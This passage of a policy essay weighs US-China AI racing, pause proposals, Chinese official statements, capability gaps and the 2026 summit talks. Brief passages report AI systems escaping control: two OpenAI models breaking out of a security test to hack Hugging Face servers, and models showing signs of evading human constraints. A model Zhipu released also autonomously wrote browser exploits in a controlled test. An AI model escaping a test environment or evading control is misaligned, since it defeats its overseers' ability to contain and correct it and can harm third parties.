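Amodei shares some of Aschenbrenner's fear of losing to China but wants to go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that building AI too fast is reckless and that not building it could leave it to "authoritarian powers." In a second essay, from the end of November, he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

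Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long." Lifland therefore reverses Aschenbrenner's order and says America should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland thinks America should resume, going only as fast as it must to stay ahead, and try to slow China down.

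Lifland asks for much more than talks. Under his plan, unlike Mowshowitz's call to "pick up the phone", America would lose some of its lead before anyone knew whether Beijing would agree. Talking first and pausing only if China did too would preserve the lead, but would do less to convince Beijing that America was serious. The better choice depends on how much Beijing doubts American sincerity.

It is also unclear what would count as a sufficient lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities America must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Bessent called America "the undisputed leader in the world" when he announced the talks in May, so by his standard the condition had already been met. The administration has kept talking since. According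 to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said in November that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails."

### Gwern's question

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks commentators who favor racing what they would do if America reached AGI a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI was possible, have a good idea of how to build it, and start a crash program of its own. America could try to wreck that program by hacking, bomb it, placate China by sharing the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth while its lead disappeared. Gwern wants racers to choose one and explain why a real government would carry it out, and calls it "unserious" to plan on asking the AGI for ideas.

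Aschenbrenner answers this objection, though many who repeat his conclusion do not. He expects the leader to pull further ahead because AGI would soon produce superintelligence. The United States would then use its lead to get China to agree to a nonproliferation regime backed by American military power. Mowshowitz also doubts that others would catch up, unless they stole the model. If both are right, the leader's supremacy would not simply end after the year Gwern describes. But the plan still requires an American president to threaten a nuclear power with force and be willing to use it.

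The nuclear history that Aschenbrenner cites as his model gives reason to doubt his argument. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later, and Washington was not willing to start a war to prevent that. The two governments drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, when both had large arsenals. America's monopoly did not produce the agreement, although a monopoly on superintelligence might be far more powerful than one on the bomb.

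### Frightening Beijing first

The economics writer Noah Smith proposes a different precondition in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), whose subtitle includes the words "We need to make CHINA properly scared." The other missing piece is to scare the remaining skeptics. Smith was writing in the week when an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the risk that AI could kill everyone drew enormous public attention in America. He points out that this fear was not new among researchers. In a large survey published in 2024, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent.

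That alarm had not spread to Beijing in the same form. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that such warnings feel "remote and distinctly Western" to many people in China. It suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible.

In the payoff example, Smith's condition amounts to lowering Beijing's payoff for winning alone from 5 to 3, so that reassurance about American intentions can start to work. The same condition applies to Washington, where Johnson and others talk as though coming second were the only way to lose.

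But this is a weak reason to put off talks, since they are one of the few ways to change Beijing's mind. American officials could show their Chinese counterparts evidence of models evading control, and Chinese scientists could test whether their own models do the same. The Chinese tests would probably persuade Beijing more, because it has little reason to trust a rival's evidence, especially when that rival is asking it to slow down and refusing to sell it chips.

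## What the evidence shows about China and about the talks

How much persuading Beijing needs depends on what it is trying to build, and American officials often assume they know. The host of a Brookings discussion played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," then pointed out that the two countries have different goals as well as different strategies.

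### What Beijing wants from AI

China's leaders talk mostly about putting AI to use. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is now "far and away" the technology they care about most, but that Xi sees it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. The government's main policy is called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or scientific research. Sheehan said that Americans ask whether every new result means AGI is close, while China's political leaders don't approach the results with that conclusion already in mind.

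Official writing from 2026 fits this description. Xinhua, the state news agency, summarized Xi's July speech on AI in Shanghai in *Let AI Continually Improve the Well-Being of All Humanity* (2026). Xi said AI should serve every industry, drive growth and remain a tool that people could trust and control. Yang Jianlei went further in *What Do We Need More as AI Grows Stronger?* (2026), an article in the Communist Party magazine Red Flag Manuscripts. Yang described AI in Marxist terms as a new tool of production and dismissed the idea that it is a second kind of mind. He thought global competition was shifting from the size of models to their practical use, where China's factories and plentiful electricity would give it an advantage.

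That view is convenient for a country short of chips. Yang admitted that China still depends on others for the best training chips, and he hoped it could escape what he called the Western habit of piling up computing power. He also wanted China to lead instead of following. Beijing's preference for applications may be sincere, but it may not last once China has enough chips.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. According to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has the same goal. Some firms also talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very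 plain idea."

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who considers himself an outlier for taking these ambitions seriously, told Thompson that the Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. They expect to copy the results of American labs' hard work on alignment and security. If alignment is as hard as Mowshowitz believes, the American labs may not have a solution to copy.

Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI much more than in superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Few of them picture software suddenly improving itself beyond human control. Qian suspects that each country imagines the kind of AGI it is best equipped to build.

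Others in China already treat AI self-improvement as something to regulate. On November 20, Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed four limits on AI, which Xiao (2026) reported in *How Do We Draw Boundaries for AI Agents?* Under one, an AI system may improve itself but not approve its own evolution, so a human would have to sign off. Under another, it may make its own plans but not rewrite its final goals.

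Two years later, Helberg's 2024 claim that "China is racing towards AGI" therefore seems to describe Chinese companies better than the Chinese government. That is only partly reassuring, since America's leading labs are also private companies and reached the frontier without a Manhattan Project. But the distinction matters for diplomacy, because a government that has not staked its prestige on reaching superintelligence first has less to give up in an agreement. Beijing also has plenty of power over its companies if it decides to use it.

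### The warning in *Qiushi*

On November 16, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article closer to Yudkowsky's warnings than to "AI+". Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing added that no country could manage such risks alone.

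According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The translation is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

The passage is also a small part of a long article. Qing spent far more space on deepfakes, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the slowness of international rule-making. Qing also attacked "individual countries" for repeated unilateral export controls and blamed those controls for destroying trust between the major powers. The article does not call for a slowdown. Qing advised starting with non-sensitive topics such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

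*Qiushi*'s website ran the warning again on November 27, in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). This was an excerpt from the same article, so it adds little as evidence, though the editors evidently did not regret publishing the warning.

Earlier Chinese statements were milder. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan (2026) responded that loss of control was a real risk but no reason to stop developing AI, and blamed the accident on America's market-first approach. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. The essay did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke (2026) noted in *AI Armageddon Looks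 Different From China*. Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence campaigns that could disturb social stability, and then about cyberattacks. That month, China also dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering."

A minister's essay is probably a better guide to policy than one paragraph in a journal. But the Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, and the journal's editors print claims about the end of humanity only deliberately. It is reasonable to conclude that the idea has become respectable in Beijing but is not yet policy. That still helps Mowshowitz's case, because in 2024 the belief that China's government could see the common danger rested largely on Yudkowsky's confidence that it would.

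The same test applies to Washington. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Bessent, who announced the new talks in May, has said it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China. Sheehan doubts this, and finds that nuclear security specialists have trouble believing superintelligence would let one country disarm another. But in the payoff example, Bessent is a negotiator who thinks winning alone is worth 5.

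### How far behind is China?

By the best available measure, leading Chinese models are about six months behind American ones. That measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model released on October 23, 2026, scores 162. The first American model to beat that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, on April 23 of that year. A commenter, StanislavKrym, made this comparison from Epoch's scores in a reply on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026).

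Other estimates fall on both sides of this one. Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, relays a four-month estimate from Mozilla that covers only models whose weights anyone can download. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap may reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Epoch's own staff had found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The staff compared the best downloadable model with the best closed ones, which is slightly different from comparing China with America.

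Benchmarks can also give very different pictures of the same company. In July, British and American government testers examined the hacking ability of an earlier Kimi model, K3. Their assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a test of whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability*. Three months later, Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Is Hot on America's Heels*, reported that K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that DeepSeek ranked second in the world on a cybersecurity test. Chinese labs may have improved a great deal between July and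 October, but the tests also measure different things, so Mowshowitz's old caution about Chinese benchmark scores still applies.

The American labs have also advanced since October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, 12 points above K3.1 Pro, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. A gap in months measures how long ago America was where China is now, not how long China will take to reach 174, which depends partly on computing power. Bogaart and colleagues put America's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

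Mo Abu Baker argues that America could pause for one month without risking its lead, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin a pause without waiting for an international agreement. The arithmetic supports this, since a one-month pause would shrink a six-month lead to five months if Chinese labs kept up their present pace. The lead might shrink by even less, because labs that copy the leader would have less to copy during the pause.

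On the current estimate, the six months that Aschenbrenner was willing to spend on safety would use up America's entire lead, and Lifland's many years would far exceed it. The lead gives the labs enough time to stop and fix a problem they have found, but not to work out how to control superintelligence if that is as hard as Mowshowitz thinks. America would need China to slow down as well to get that much time.

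A model that is six months behind can still do harm. Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, a downloadable model from Zhipu, attack six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test. It built exploits on its own for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download such a model, including the terrorists and criminals Bessent says he is worried about, and American labs cannot prevent that by staying ahead.

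### From Geneva to Washington

The governments' first meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, did not lead to a second. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter issue from May 2026, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the nuclear statement six months later. That is plausible, though the Biden administration was also pressing Beijing on AI through other channels.

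Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, ended a two-year freeze in talks, at least formally. China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments, but did not say what it would cover. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off." He seemed to have something broader in mind than Bessent's concern with nonstate actors.

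Chinese scholars made more specific suggestions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed that the two countries compare safety-testing methods and rehearse for AI emergencies. She worried that one government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to bring Britain, France and Russia into the nuclear pledge and spell out what it required. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favored exchanging reports of safety incidents, but warned that China would not accept rules that America wrote alone.

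These scholars do not speak for the government, but their proposals are closer to Mowshowitz's concerns than *Qiushi*'s list of safe topics is. The two countries could cooperate on flood warnings, for example, without learning anything about each other's most advanced models.

Bessent said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but Beijing never confirmed this. Almost 17 weeks after the summit, they had not started. On September 10, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that they might open later that month, around Xi's visit to Washington. She argued for modest aims: each side should learn what the other fears and how it is addressing those fears, and both should keep the subject out of their trade disputes. Her proposal nearly matches the first of Mowshowitz's two demands, though she was not writing about him.

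Expectations for the visit were mixed. Shortly beforehand, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither was ready to slow down but that the two countries had plenty to discuss. Gewirtz had worked on the Biden administration's attempts at talks. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe had by then put AI at the top of the agenda.

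The May and September summits produced little. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs worth $30 billion and extended their trade truce to January 10, 2027. They also agreed to improve communication about AI risks, but without specifying a sum or a date.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

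Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, jacquesthibs reports, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to put "joint guardrails" on AI. Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. If so, this would go beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a human who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it would still count as "involved".

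China's account is shorter and more cautious. In the Xinhua report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi addresses AI in one sentence, saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against its risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." According to the report, Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence." Xinhua mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, so its reporters were willing to describe an agreement when Beijing considered there to be one.

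The two accounts are compatible. Xi may well have nodded at the idea of guardrails, and his remark about human control fits what Bessent described. The safest reading is that the leaders share a general aim but have not settled what either country must do to achieve it.

Mowshowitz covered the news a week later in *AI #196*, in a section named "A Little Too Super" after Trump's remark that superintelligence "may be too super." His summary in the table of contents, "There are going to be some joint guardrails," repeats Trump's promise, and its tone could be hopeful or dry.

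Washington was meanwhile making the atmosphere worse. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new US curbs on AI chips among the things that could undo the goodwill, and Ng describes friction over chip restrictions in the background of the meeting. Mowshowitz would presumably welcome both tighter controls and better talks, but Qing's complaint in *Qiushi* that same week suggests that Beijing thinks the two conflict.

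The governments also disagree about who should take part. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. China wants the UN to play a large part, alongside the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026. An agreement between the two countries alone would avoid Kratsios's objection, but Cai has warned against letting a few powers run AI as a closed club.

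Nothing the two governments have published since 2023 requires either of them to delay a model, limit its training or admit an inspector. They have agreed several times to talk and have twice endorsed human control in some form. The incident channel that Stan reported comes closest to a working commitment, because a government using it would have to tell a rival about an accident it would rather hide, but nobody has used it yet, so its value is still unclear.

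George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that both sides might want to start with "something relatively easy" to build trust. He was contrasting farm trade, an easier subject, with AI and chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, shortly before the trade truce expires.
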